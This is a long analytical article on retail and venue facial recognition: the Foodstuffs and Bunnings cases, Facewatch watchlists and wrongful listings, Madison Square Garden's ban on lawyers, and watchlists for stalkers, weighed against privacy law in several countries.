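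In the best-known case, staff at a New World in Rotorua barred a Māori woman even though she showed them identification. For privacy reasons, Foodstuffs didn't record the ethnicity of the people it misidentified, so the trial can't show whether errors fell more heavily on Māori and Pacific shoppers. Michael Webster, the privacy commissioner, had raised this concern at the start. After two misidentifications, Foodstuffs raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5% on the product's own scale, according to Simpson Grierson.

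Staff made nine wrong approaches and averted about 100 events, or roughly one wrong approach for every 11 events averted. If every unclear record were a wrong approach, staff would have wrongly approached slightly more than one person for each event averted. The true ratio is probably much closer to the first. Still, in the passage that Sagen quotes, the evaluator thought it most likely that face recognition increases false approaches, because staff approach more people.

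### Whether milder measures would do

Bunnings plans to keep its guards, CCTV, number-plate recognition and body-worn cameras, and to add entry and exit gates at 70 sites. John Pane, who chairs the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, told Information Age that the existing cameras are "effectively the same thing" as face recognition. But the two aren't equivalent for preventing an assault, because an ordinary camera gives staff no warning.

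Guards are a more serious alternative because they can deal with strangers as well as known offenders, and they don't need anyone's face template. A majority of people Foodstuffs surveyed preferred more security staff to face recognition in principle, according to the regulator's report as Sagen quotes it. Foodstuffs prefers to cite another survey, in which 79% of more than 1,000 adults accepted the technology in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1%. Both results can be true, since people may accept face recognition but still prefer guards.

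The trial could have partly settled this if some stores had spent the same money on extra guards instead of cameras. None did, and the data from the control stores were too poor to show how well ordinary security was working. Sagen concludes that the company never demonstrated necessity and that its continued use of face recognition is unlawful. The regulator found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act, but it limited that finding to the trial and the safeguards then in place, and asked for improvements before any permanent use.

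Much of this disagreement comes from how each side defines the problem, and the Australian tribunal had to choose between the two definitions. One is that known offenders come back unrecognised, which only some form of recognition can solve, almost by definition. The other is that staff get hurt, in which case guards, gates, more people on the late shift and a locked cabinet for the axes are alternatives to the cameras. These measures might also prevent some of the 72% of violent incidents at Bunnings that repeat offenders don't cause.

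### Bunnings before the tribunal

Bunnings scanned everyone who entered its participating stores in Victoria and New South Wales between November 2018 and November 2021. *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool*, a 2024 announcement by the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, gives the number of stores as 63. The regulator later gave it as 62. One count may include the store that ran the first two-month pilot.

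Australia's Privacy Act generally requires consent before a company collects sensitive information, including biometric data. Bunnings relied on two exceptions in section 16A, both of which require the company to reasonably believe that the collection is necessary for a particular purpose. The first purpose is to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. The second is to take appropriate action against unlawful activity that affects the company's business. In 2024, the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, decided that neither exception covered the system.

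On 4 February 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal set that part of her decision aside (*Bunnings Group Limited and Privacy Commissioner*, ARTA 130 of 2026). Most legal accounts, including Bright Law's *Case note* and Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC*, identify the unlawful-activity exception as the one that applied. Vladimirova's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* quotes the serious-threat exception instead. The OAIC refers to "exemptions" for combatting retail crime and protecting people from violence.

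*Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, by the law firm KWM, gives the fullest account of the tribunal's reasoning. Kind had argued that the relevant problem was all retail crime at Bunnings, including first offences, which a watchlist can't detect. The tribunal accepted the company's narrower description, repeat offending by known people. It read "necessary" as more than helpful but less than essential. It then asked whether Bunnings had reasonable grounds to believe the system was necessary, considering its suitability, the availability of less intrusive measures, and whether the intrusion was proportionate to the benefit.

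Kind had used the same three factors and reached the opposite result. The tribunal required only that the company's view be reasonably open to it. Bunnings has huge stores with several entrances, including some for cars, and stocks axes, screwdrivers and drills on its shelves. No other security measure could identify repeat offenders in the same way. The system also deleted unmatched customers' data almost instantly, which weighed heavily in its favour.

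The evidence of effectiveness looks thinner. KWM reports that the tribunal relied on the significant number of matches and alerts the system had produced. But Rite Aid's system also produced thousands of alerts, and many were worthless. According to Squire Patton Boggs, Bunnings also presented evidence of how the system had prevented repeat offending in its stores. But the legal test is whether a sensible company could believe scanning was necessary, so the tribunal never had to find that it was in fact necessary or estimate how much violence it prevented.

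Vladimirova, who teaches law at Monash University, objects that retailers will now need only a "risk-management narrative" built on staff testimony. That goes a little too far, because a retailer must still satisfy the three factors and show real circumstances of its own. Her deeper objection, which is harder to answer, is that a test based on the collector's belief gives the shop's view of the risk legal weight that the customer's view of the scan doesn't get.

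The tribunal upheld the regulator's other main findings. Bunnings had made no formal, structured and documented assessment of the privacy risks before it started. Neither its privacy policy nor the privacy poster in its stores mentioned face recognition. A notice at the entrance said that surveillance "may include facial recognition", but didn't tell customers that the shop was collecting sensitive information. The company argued that a fuller policy would alert offenders. The tribunal answered that advance warning can deter them. The Foodstuffs evaluation is consistent with that, since it attributes about half of face recognition's effect to deterrence.

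Kind did not appeal the ruling. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she calls it a useful case study "rather than a green light". The tribunal has marked the ruling as a guidance decision, so its non-judicial members must generally take it into account in similar cases.

*Privacy commissioner updates guidance on facial recognition technology in retail spaces* (Dino, 2026) reports that the updated guidance explains consent, the exceptions and the governance the regulator expects. The guidance requires a separate assessment of each proposed use, and the regulator wants retailers to take a precautionary approach. The government promised broader reforms in 2023, including a test of whether a use of personal information is fair and reasonable, but LSJ, a journal for lawyers, reports that it has yet to implement them.

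Retailers haven't waited for those reforms. On 1 December 2026, Bunnings announced that it would bring face recognition to South Australia from February 2027 and to most of its other Australian stores during the year. The regulator told Information Age that it had played no part in approving the plan. Two supermarket chains, Coles and Woolworths, have also begun trials in Australia, according to RMIT's *Supermarket facial recognition trials sharpen the debate over safety and privacy*. Supermarkets sell few tools that could be used as weapons, such as axes, so the features that distinguished Bunnings from most retailers will be of limited help in justifying their use of face recognition.

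### The cost to everyone else

During the Bunnings trial, the system kept an unmatched customer's data for a few thousandths of a second, and the planned rollout would keep it for up to two seconds. No employee sees the picture, and the shop learns nothing about the person. On this view, the scan intrudes less on a customer than a guard's glance does, because the guard might remember her.

The tribunal held that even momentary storage counts as collecting sensitive information, and it called the system a significant intrusion. Lauren Perry, a technology specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, contrasts perhaps a handful of people on a watchlist with the "literally millions of Australians" who must give up biometric data to shop at a hardware store.

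The Foodstuffs trial made about 2.3 million scans for each event it averted. This ratio matters only if a deleted scan does some harm. If each does a little, the total could outweigh a lot of disorderly conduct, though it's hard to see it outweighing a stabbing.

The more troubling problem is that the shop now has a working identification system at its door. Customers can't check the short retention setting or stop a later manager from changing it. Tom Sulston of the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch warns that an employer could use the same cameras to time its workers' toilet breaks. This is only a possibility, but it would require no new equipment and would harm the staff the system is supposed to protect.

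New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner treated the safeguards in Foodstuffs' trial as part of the justification. It judged the intrusion high because the cameras captured every visitor, but found that the trial's rules reduced it to an acceptable level. A company that uses such cameras without these rules therefore can't rely on the finding. The rules limited each watchlist, gave access only to trained staff, banned using the images to train software, and required matched images to be deleted by midnight if staff took no action on them. The Office also told Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affects accuracy and staff responses.

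Whether scanning everyone is justified also depends on the kind of shop. Someone who dislikes being scanned can avoid a sports shop, but a sign at a supermarket door gives them little choice. Simpson Grierson reports that 95% of New Zealanders shop with one of the two big grocery groups in any given week. Also, only 67% of the customers Foodstuffs surveyed knew that their store used face recognition.

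### How other laws treat the same argument

New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code has applied to new systems since 3 November 2025 and to older ones since 3 August 2026, according to News Wire. An organisation must show that its use of biometrics is necessary and proportionate and that it has considered less intrusive options. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the code permits a limited trial before the necessity requirement takes effect. This is sensible if the trial produces evidence, since a shop can hardly prove that a system works without using it. Woolworths hasn't said how long its Auckland trial, which falls under the code, will run.

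In the European Union, a shop's face recognition system can be unlawful whether or not it works. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people unless one of a few conditions applies. One is explicit consent, but the people a shop is looking for would refuse it. Another is substantial public interest, which requires a basis in EU or national law that provides safeguards.

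In 2020, Mercadona, Spain's largest supermarket chain, tested live face recognition to look for people whom courts had convicted and ordered to stay away from its stores or employees. The list was careful by industry standards, because judges rather than store managers had decided who belonged on it. The Spanish data protection agency nevertheless fined the company €2.52 million in 2021, after a reduction for prompt payment. It held that an order against a particular offender couldn't justify processing the biometric data of every customer and employee, including children, and that Spanish law provided no public-interest basis for doing so.

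Britain kept the wording of Article 9 when it left the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 includes a condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts. When the ICO investigated Facewatch, it accepted crime prevention as a legitimate purpose. A supermarket in London may therefore be able to scan shoppers' faces even though the same prohibition can stop one in Valencia from doing so.

American law varies even more. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to inform people in writing and obtain a written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The act has no general exception for preventing crime. A live watchlist is nearly impossible to run lawfully in Illinois because a shop can't get a signature from everyone before the camera scans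 them.

By contrast, Washington State's 2017 biometric law exempts security purposes, explicitly including shoplifting prevention. Many states have no specific rule. The FTC acted against Rite Aid under its general power over unfair business practices. It can use that power once a company has caused harm, but this gives a careful retailer little guidance in advance.

Illinois requires consent, and Spain requires legislation, before the benefits of scanning are considered, so the shop's argument fails in both places even if repeat offenders are dangerous and recognition helps. These rules prevent companies from deciding for themselves whether the benefits justify scanning, which is an advantage given how uncertain the Foodstuffs estimate is. But they also prevent a shop with an exceptional problem from using a tool that might protect its staff from attack. The Australian approach can allow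 that shop to use it, provided somebody checks the shop's reasons.

### Staff and stock

Companies tend to present violence and theft together, and the tribunal's ruling covers both. Scanning intrudes on other customers equally whether it targets violence or theft, but the case for it is much stronger for violence. A shop can insure against theft or spread the cost over its prices, but it can't compensate a cashier for a permanent injury in the same way.

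New Zealand's regulator made a similar distinction. It told Foodstuffs that, before any permanent use, it should limit its criteria to genuinely harmful behaviour and not extend them to lower-level crime such as shoplifting. The distinction was still slightly unclear, because the trial covered high-value theft as well as violence and threats. Elsewhere, stores openly use the technology against ordinary theft. Some Grocery Outlet stores around San Francisco, for example, use watchlists to deter shoplifting (Yu, 2026, *Grocery Outlet uses facial recognition technology at some Bay Area stores*).

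Retailers can reply that theft often leads to violence. The Australian Retail Council says repeat offenders are up to four times as likely to be violent. A thief who meets resistance may well lash out. But that risk is a better reason to list people who have already threatened someone than to list every shoplifter. Approaching a shoplifter at the door can also start the confrontation the shop wanted to avoid. Foodstuffs' chief executive said that about half the time the safest response was simply to observe.

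Public support may also be narrower than retailers suggest. In polling for the council, 81% of Australians supported using the technology to identify people who had threatened retail staff with a weapon, and 80% supported using it to identify people who had physically assaulted workers or customers. Both questions were about violence, so the results don't show that people would accept the same scan to catch someone for petty theft.

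A shop that adds 900 shoplifters to a watchlist of 100 violent people can expect about ten times as many false alerts. If most alerts are for theft, and many of those are wrong, staff may react more slowly to an alert about a violent person. A list limited to violent offenders therefore protects staff better and is easier to justify.

It is unsettled in Australian law whether loss of property alone can justify scanning every customer. Kmart, a discount chain, used face recognition mainly against refund fraud, in which people return goods they never bought. It is challenging a separate 2025 determination by the privacy commissioner, and the tribunal has scheduled hearings for early 2027. Refund fraud is unlawful activity, so the exception that most lawyers think permitted Bunnings's scanning could apply, but Kmart would have to show that scanning every customer's face is a proportionate response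 to the fraud.

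## Ban lists: who is added, who shares them and how people get off

The case for scanning shoppers' faces depends on the right people being on the list. At Mercadona in Spain, judges had decided who belonged on it. In a British shop, an employee usually makes the accusation, and a private company may decide whether to accept it.

Facewatch, which supplies Sainsbury's, runs a list of this kind. More than 125 retailers used the list in mid-2026, and Facewatch sent them nearly 300,000 alerts in the first half of the year, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. That is about 1,650 a day. An alert means only that the system matched someone entering a shop to a face on the list, whether or not they came to steal. The total therefore rises when the company adds cameras or faces, even if crime stays the same.

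### From an incident to an entry

Suppose a guard thinks he saw a man slip a bottle of whisky into his coat. An employee with a Facewatch account writes up the incident, adds pictures from the shop's cameras and signs a witness statement. According to Facewatch's privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, the statement has to show that an offence took place and that there are reasonable grounds to suspect the man of it. If Facewatch accepts the report after reviewing it, it adds the man to its database as a "subject of interest". It doesn't add anyone its software estimates to be under 18 or over 79, unless they have put someone's safety at risk.

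The shop doesn't have to call the police. SmarterArticles bases its description of the process on a legal complaint about Facewatch and Southern Co-op that Big Brother Watch's lawyers drafted in 2022. At that time, shops could report incidents up to two years old, in categories that included verbal abuse, "urban explorer" and "other", none of which has to involve a crime. Facewatch replied that it didn't accept reports of "unwanted conduct" and required documented evidence of a crime. The categories don't prove that Facewatch approved such entries, though it would be odd to offer shops a category that reviewers always had to reject.

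The legal basis is the British condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts. The processing must be necessary for that purpose, asking for consent must be likely to defeat that purpose, and there must be a substantial public interest. Facewatch published an opinion from the barrister Dean Armstrong QC that it met all three requirements. The condition does not require a conviction or a charge.

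There is a good reason to list people on reasonable suspicion instead of waiting for a conviction. A man who threatens a cashier with a knife may not come to trial for a year, and the cashier needs to know if he walks in tomorrow. Reasonable suspicion is also roughly what a British police officer needs to arrest someone, but a person under arrest hears the accusation and can answer it. The reviewer at Facewatch works from an account written by the accuser and pictures the accuser chose. With these, the reviewer can notice a missing signature or a report that describes no crime, but probably can't catch a false statement that is complete and confident.

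### Byron Long's cat treats

On 9 April 2025, Byron Long, 66, bought cat treats for £7 at a B&M store in Cardiff. When he came back on 29 April, an employee told him in front of other customers that he had stolen £75 worth of goods on the earlier visit and was barred. Shipton (2026) reports in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* that Long eventually obtained the camera footage, which showed him paying.

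B&M apologised to Long, had his data removed from Facewatch and offered him a £25 voucher, which he rejected as an insult. Facewatch told him that its authorised users must confirm the accuracy of what they submit, and that it had suspended the user responsible as soon as the error was discovered. Long said the incident had seriously affected his already fragile mental health and that he hadn't been back to the store.

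When staff confronted Long, they were three days from deleting the footage, according to Biometric Update. The store therefore kept its recordings for a little over three weeks, while an entry on the list can last a year. If Long had next gone shopping in June, he would still have been on the list but unable to prove that he had paid. The shop has a reason to save the pictures that support an accusation, but it deletes the rest of the recording on schedule, including the part at the till, unless somebody thinks to keep it. Requiring shops to keep footage of the whole visit for as long as the entry lasts would cost very little.

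In February 2026, staff at a Home Bargains ordered Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old retired health and safety professional from Chester, to leave without his shopping because the system had flagged him as a shoplifter. SmarterArticles reports that he rang the number on the Facewatch poster and reached a recording telling him to send an email. Long at least knew the date and value of the theft he had to disprove, but Clayton learned the reason for his removal only through a subject access request, a formal demand for a copy of one's personal data. Somebody had wrongly associated him with a shoplifting incident.

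### What the next shop receives

Facewatch is legally responsible for the list as its data controller, and it alerts shops other than the one that made the report. According to the 2022 complaint, it shared entries within eight miles in London and up to 46 miles in very rural areas. An eight-mile radius covers about 200 square miles, a third of the area of Greater London, while a 46-mile radius covers about 6,600 square miles, more than four fifths of the area of Wales. Rural areas have fewer shops per square mile, but a person wrongly listed there may have to drive a very long way for groceries.

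Some geographic limit is much better than none. Rite Aid had no effective one, and a picture from the Bronx set off alerts in Los Angeles. Facewatch also doesn't let subscribers browse the list. They can see the incidents they uploaded. For anyone else, they receive an alert with pictures, the similarity score, the type of offence and any warning marker, such as one for violence. Facewatch describes this as the minimum it needs to share.

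Because of this restraint, staff in the second shop can compare the face in front of them with the pictures, but they can't check the accusation, since they receive neither the witness statement nor the footage. UK law sets stricter conditions for decisions that a computer makes alone, and the ICO expects any human involvement to have a meaningful influence on the outcome. In its notice, Facewatch treats the rights concerning automated decisions as inapplicable because people are involved. That reasoning is fair for identifying the man, but the guard who sends him away knows nothing about the alleged theft beyond a label.

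In its guidance, the ICO tells retailers to share only what is "proportionate and necessary" for their purpose, Biometric Update reports. A man who attacked a cashier may well be dangerous in the next shop too, so there is a strong case for warning its staff. It's harder to justify warning other shops in town about someone over a single disputed theft of £75.

Mistakes matter more as the network grows. SC Media's *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026) reports that the supermarket, which is expanding the system to 200 stores, claims 90% of the people it identifies don't return. Sainsbury's understandably counts this as a success, but the figure also includes any innocent people who stay away out of embarrassment.

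The retrospective searches that Tesco is adopting across its 3,000 stores can improve a list, because linking four thefts to one man is better evidence that he is a repeat offender than a guard's memory. They can also cause lasting mistakes. When a live system makes a false match, the person has one unpleasant encounter and staff can then dismiss the alert. But if an investigator accepts a false match in stored footage, one man's thefts are added to another man's record. The second man then looks like a repeat offender, and he may learn of it only when somebody acts on the file.

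### Four seconds to the police

The four-second police alerts are part of a crime management platform that Facewatch announced on 30 June 2026 and planned to launch in the autumn. The system would send an alert only when a "high-risk offender" enters a protected store, according to Asian Trader's *Facewatch to launch UK-first real-time police alert capability*.

SmarterArticles reports that Facewatch started a live test of a free service called Facewatch Live on 23 October. The service combines incident reports, camera footage and witness statements into case files for participating police forces. Facewatch declined to say which forces accept the files or how many do. Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026) describes a November rollout of software that sends pictures to police. SmarterArticles treats the test as a pilot of the four-second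 alerts, but the functions it describes are for compiling case files. By the end of November, nobody had publicly named a police force that receives the live alerts.

A case file may help a person on the list, because an investigator from outside the shop can question the evidence and the investigation may clear them. A live alert sends officers towards someone who may have done nothing wrong that day. Charlie Whelton of Liberty, a civil-liberties group, points out that entering a shop isn't illegal, even for somebody previously caught shoplifting. If the person has stabbed a guard, most people would still want the police to come. But Facewatch and its subscribers, rather than a court, decide who counts as one of the "most serious offenders".

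Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, is concerned that the government's planned legal framework covers face recognition by police but not by private companies. Police called to a shop because of a match on a private list would then work under rules that didn't apply to the list. Handing over files is also risky. According to Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, the ICO found that officers in London's Metropolitan Police had used a similar platform without authorisation and had unlawfully shared the personal information of three children.

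### Getting off the list

According to Facewatch's notice, an entry lasts up to 12 months from the person's last recorded incident, or two years if the incident involved weapons, an assault causing bodily harm or the threat of either. A new incident restarts the period, which is reasonable for a persistent thief but also happens when a report names the wrong person.

Facewatch also removes an incident if there is a finding of no crime, if a court acquits the person or if proceedings stop. This rule mainly helps people who have been through the criminal process. Shops needn't call the police, so many people on the list will never have a case that could end in their favour, and they may stay on it for a year without ever being charged.

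Everyone else has to ask. They can request a copy of their data, have errors corrected, object to the processing and complain to the ICO. But they first have to know that they are listed, and Facewatch informs people through its website and signs at shop entrances. It often can't write to them individually because it doesn't have their addresses. Anyone who makes a request must also prove their identity, as Warren Rajah did with his passport.

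Staff who ask somebody to leave could solve part of this problem by handing over a slip of paper with the date of the alleged incident, a sentence on what happened and the address of a person who can reconsider the decision. That would be unwise with a violent man, but the staff at Home Bargains were already sending Clayton away, and a slip seems unlikely to have made the encounter more dangerous.

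### The case the regulator closed in 2023

The ICO investigated Facewatch after a referral from Big Brother Watch. In February 2022, it told Facewatch that the company had failed to balance its own and its subscribers' interests against the rights of individuals. The ICO (2023) listed eight provisions that Facewatch had breached, including those on fairness, the reuse of data for other purposes, retention, children's rights, and biometric and criminal-offence data. One of the eight is a recital, which helps to interpret the law but isn't binding. The ICO did accept that preventing crime was a legitimate interest.

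Facewatch sent further information twice that year, and the ICO closed the case on 28 March 2023 without taking regulatory action. The steps that satisfied the ICO are blacked out in the published letter, but its *Balancing people's privacy rights with the need to prevent crime* (2023), a blog post from the same week, lists three: Facewatch would concentrate on repeat offenders and people who commit significant offences, appoint a data protection officer, and keep vulnerable people off the list. In the letter, the ICO also recommended regular audits and reviews of the company's risk assessments. It added to the post in May that its decision was "not a blanket approval" of Facewatch or of live face recognition.

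The limit on who can be listed is the most important of these changes, but Long's entry fits it badly. A single alleged theft doesn't make him a repeat offender, and £75 is a modest sum for a "significant" offence. Facewatch's privacy notice doesn't mention the limit and refers to people reasonably suspected of "unlawful acts", which would include minor theft. Because nobody outside the company routinely checks the entries, either the company interprets "significant" broadly or its reviewers didn't apply the rule, and both remain possible.

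The ICO had warned Facewatch that it would revisit the matter if anyone reported further incidents. Big Brother Watch complained on Long's behalf, and by February 2026 the ICO was seeking information from both B&M and Facewatch. The ICO has also promised more guidance for retailers. A regulator that waits for complaints will mostly hear from people who persisted for months after being humiliated in public, and rarely from those who just changed supermarkets.

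### Mistakes and malice

Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (May 2026) reported that 21 people whom shops had wrongly flagged as criminals had been in contact with the group over the previous year. It also reported a whistleblower's claim that shops had put innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons". The whistleblower was a former security guard at a shop that used Facewatch.

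One guard's account can't show how often this happens, but it is plausible because the person with a grudge may also write the statement and pick the photograph. Facewatch warns that anyone who uploads improper data could face fines or censure from the ICO, and a signature makes lying riskier. But these deterrents work only if somebody discovers the lie, and Long's case shows that a lie can come close to going undiscovered. Having a second employee watch the footage would be a stronger safeguard. Facewatch could also look closely at any guard whose entries people dispute unusually often.

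Nick Fisher, Facewatch's chief executive, apologised to three shoppers whose cases The Guardian had investigated. He blamed human error in the stores and, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems*, called the three errors "extremely rare" compared with more than 500,000 alerts a year. Sainsbury's said that trained managers review all matches and that it had given staff extra training.

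Fisher's comparison is misleading in two ways. It treats the three cases a newspaper described as the total number of errors. It also divides by the number of alerts, which is the wrong denominator for wrongful entries. If an innocent woman is on the list and visits the shop 30 times, the system may produce 30 alerts that correctly identify her, which make the error rate look lower. One could instead have someone independent examine the evidence for a random sample of entries and report how many are unsupported.

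The campaigners' numbers also have problems. The 21 people contacted a group that campaigns against the technology, and some may have been victims of a mistaken match or a confused guard, like Rajah, rather than of a wrong entry. In Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026), Carlo also speaks of hundreds of people "being wrongly blacklisted" but gives no breakdown. TechRadar reports that staff at a Budgens accused a woman of stealing "loads of meat" a week earlier, although she and her husband hadn't visited the shop for months. Such cases show that the problem is real but don't establish how large it is.

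Polls don't settle the matter. Facewatch paid YouGov to survey 2,133 adults, and 69.5% supported face recognition to identify repeat offenders and protect retail workers. About 67% supported systems that keep only the images of "known offenders", Biometric Update reports. Long was a known offender by the software's definition. A question that accurately described the list, as people whom a shop suspects but no court has convicted, might have received a different answer. The New Zealand survey in which most people preferred extra guards also came from a company with a stake in the result, Foodstuffs. Neither poll included a question about what should happen to someone who is on a list by mistake.

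### Madison Square Garden

The entries described so far were wrong because the person hadn't done what the shop alleged. An entry can also be true but have nothing to do with safety.

Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, has used face recognition since 2018. Its owner, MSG Entertainment, insists that it uses the system entirely for customers' safety (Silverman, 2025, *How MSG became Maximum Spy Garden under Knicks owner James Dolan*). A New York City law in force since 2021 requires businesses that use such systems on customers to post a sign and forbids them to sell the data, but it doesn't regulate whom they may put on a ban list.

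In 2022, reports emerged that the company was barring lawyers from firms that were suing it, including lawyers who had no part in the lawsuits. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) describes one of them, a mother who was taking a Girl Scout troop to a show at Radio City Music Hall, another of the company's venues. Staff turned her away because of her employer. The system had identified her correctly, so a more accurate algorithm would not have let her in, and it would have kept out more of the other barred lawyers.

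A spokesperson told Lane that people have recognised each other's faces since the beginning of time and that it is now just done electronically. But an usher could never have learned the faces of everyone at a large law firm, let alone several. Law firms usually publish portraits of their lawyers, so a venue that already has the cameras can add them all to its list in an afternoon. Ushers relying on memory would have found it almost impossible to enforce this ban against a woman arriving with a group of children.

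The company also collected information on people who criticised its face recognition. Cox (2026), in *Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition*, found a document from December 2022 among files that hackers had stolen and published. It listed three activists with their contact details, follower counts and comments about the company's face recognition. One entry included a tweet asking which city council members might introduce a ban. The document doesn't establish that the company barred any of the three, but Cox reports that the company may have used face recognition to keep out a man who once made a shirt criticising its chief executive, James Dolan.

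The courts have done little to stop the lawyer ban. Some of the lawyers sued under a state law that protects ticket holders at theatres and concerts. In November 2022, a judge ordered the company to admit those with valid tickets to such events, but an appeals court overturned the order in March 2023. In May 2024, a federal judge dismissed another suit, which relied on the city's biometric law.

The state's liquor regulator took a different approach, charging that excluding the lawyers broke a rule that venues with a liquor licence must be open to the public. Dolan sued the agency and lost, so the case could continue. In July 2026, the regulator dropped the charges in a settlement. *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork* (Kost, 2026) reports that three venues paid $10,000 each over an unauthorised corporate change unrelated to the lawyers. The regulator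 said that by dropping the charges it wasn't endorsing any exclusion policy or use of face recognition. It can still examine new complaints and is reviewing whether its rules should cover access to venues.

In the same month, the company sued Wired for defamation over the magazine's reporting on its surveillance. Wired had described a leaked database with nearly 40,000 entries on prominent people. The company calls the database a customer relations tool. According to Law360's *MSG Claims Wired Lied In Article About Celebrity 'Risk' List*, the company denies surveilling and targeting LGBTQIA celebrities, and Wired calls the company's allegations "baseless and ridiculous".

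A bill in the city council would prohibit businesses open to the public from using biometric recognition to identify or verify customers. By August 2026, 28 of the council's 51 members had sponsored it and the mayor's administration supported it, but the council's speaker had not yet backed it. Customers could claim up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation. The bill would end the use of face recognition to exclude lawyers, but it would also prevent the arena from using it to look for a man who had threatened to kill a singer.

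### What makes an entry protective

A narrower rule would leave the cameras in place but require every entry on the list to be based on the person's conduct. An arena could list a lawyer for shoving an usher, regardless of her employer. It couldn't list people just for who they are, whom they work for or what they think, so the mother at Radio City would not be on the list. Threats would count as conduct, so a venue could list someone for a message promising to hurt a performer, but not for a tweet calling for a ban on face recognition.

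The definition of self-protection has to leave out harm from lawsuits, bad reviews and political campaigns. Otherwise, an operator could call almost any exclusion protective. The company could object that lawsuits harm it too, so keeping its opponents' lawyers out is self-protection. That is true in a loose sense, but suing is a lawful way for other people to protect themselves against the company.

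A conduct rule wouldn't have helped Long, because his entry did describe conduct. He needed someone other than his accuser to look at the evidence, and the evidence to be kept until he could ask for it. The standard of proof could reasonably vary with urgency. A shop might list a man immediately after a violent incident, on one employee's word, and delete the entry after a month unless a second person has watched the footage and confirmed it.

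How widely an entry is shared and how long it is kept should depend on the danger the person poses. Facewatch already keeps entries for weapons and assaults longer. It could share entries on the same basis, sending warnings about violence to nearby shops and keeping reports of petty theft in the store that made them. The Garden's ban on a firm's lawyers, by contrast, ended when the firm's litigation did, so a lawyer could get back in if the client dropped the case. Tying a ban to litigation puts pressure on the person excluded, whether or not they are dangerous.

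An appeal needs someone who can delete the entry and who didn't create it. A shared list has an advantage here that its critics tend to overlook, because the company running it can refuse entries. Facewatch requires a suspected crime and a signed statement, so if it applies its own rules, it would refuse an upload of lawyers' portraits. Madison Square Garden kept its own list, so no outside company could refuse its entries. A wrong entry on a single business's list does less damage because it bars the person from fewer places, but the business can add anyone it likes.

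## Recognising a known person: stalkers, home cameras and smart glasses

A performer with a stalker often knows who he is, as does a woman whose former husband keeps turning up at her door, so neither has to search the web for a name. They want a warning when his face appears, and a very short watchlist can provide one. Concert venues, doorbell cameras and prototype smart glasses all offer some version of this.

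### Stalkers at the gate

Reports of the cameras at Taylor Swift's 2018 Rose Bowl concert first relied on one witness, Mike Downing, the chief security officer of a venue company. In 2019 the supplier, an event marketing and security firm called ISM Connect, told Gizmodo that Swift's tour had used its FanGuard system, which put large screens with cameras at venue entrances. The system therefore probably ran at other stops besides the Rose Bowl. The Guardian, cited by Gizmodo, reported that the firm had promoted the screens as "selfie stations" with Swift trivia.

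The two accounts differ on what happened to the pictures. Downing said photos went to a "command post" in Nashville. ISM Connect said it stored nothing about people who didn't match, and sent no information about the general public to any central post. Both could be true if only possible matches went to Nashville. The firm told Gizmodo that Swift's team would have to explain what happened after an identification. The firm didn't say how many stalkers, if any, the system found, so the case shows that a tour can run such a system but not that the system protected anyone.

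Fans had little chance to object. The Rose Bowl told IPVM that it regularly used face recognition and that signs at every entrance warned visitors their image might be captured. The signs didn't mention a biometric scan. The ACLU, a US civil-liberties group, sympathised with performers who fear stalkers but said that security staff had "essentially tricked" fans into showing their faces to a camera. It wanted the venue to tell people about the scan before they bought a ticket.

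One argument for hiding the camera is that a stalker who knows about it will avoid being photographed. But he might also stay at home, which is what the performer wants, and a camera he doesn't know about can't deter him.

Documented uses of this kind since 2018 are scarce. Fight for the Future's *Taylor Swift got MSG to turn off facial recognition for her wedding* (2026) lists Madison Square Garden, Radio City Music Hall and the Sphere in Las Vegas among the only US concert halls with face recognition. All three belong to James Dolan's companies, which used the technology to keep out lawyers. If the campaign group's account of the wedding is right, the arena can switch the system off for an event when the customer is important enough, which someone with an ordinary ticket can't ask for.

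### When a judge has approved the entry

Suppose the only person on a singer's watchlist is a man whom a court has ordered to stay away from her. This is about the strongest case for private face recognition, mainly because someone other than the singer has examined the accusation.

In California, for example, a person who seeks a civil harassment restraining order must prove the harassment by clear and convincing evidence, and the man gets notice and a hearing. The order can last up to five years, and the court can renew it. A judge can also issue a temporary order within about a day, before hearing his side, to cover the weeks until the hearing. A watchlist based on these orders has most of the safeguards that shop ban lists lack. The entry describes conduct, the man knows about it and has had a chance to answer, and the order's expiry gives the operator a date for deleting his template.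 American states generally have to enforce each other's protection orders, so the operator can use the list in other states during a tour.

If a court has ordered a man to keep 100 yards from a singer, his presence at her concert may itself be an offence, unlike a known shoplifter's return to a shop. When an alert flags him, security staff can compare his face with the photograph, check his name against the order and call the police without having to guess what he intends.

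When a watchlist holds one face or a handful, false alerts are rare even in a stadium crowd, because each passing face is compared with so few others. But a short list also weakens the case for using software at all. ISM Connect described its cameras as an improvement on guards who carried books of photographs. A guard can't learn 300 faces from a book, but most could learn one, and might recognise it more reliably than software using a poorly placed camera. The software has the advantage when tens of thousands of people come through many gates in an hour or two, because a guard who is checking bags will miss faces. A venue with two doors and 800 seats would find it hard to justify the software on those grounds.

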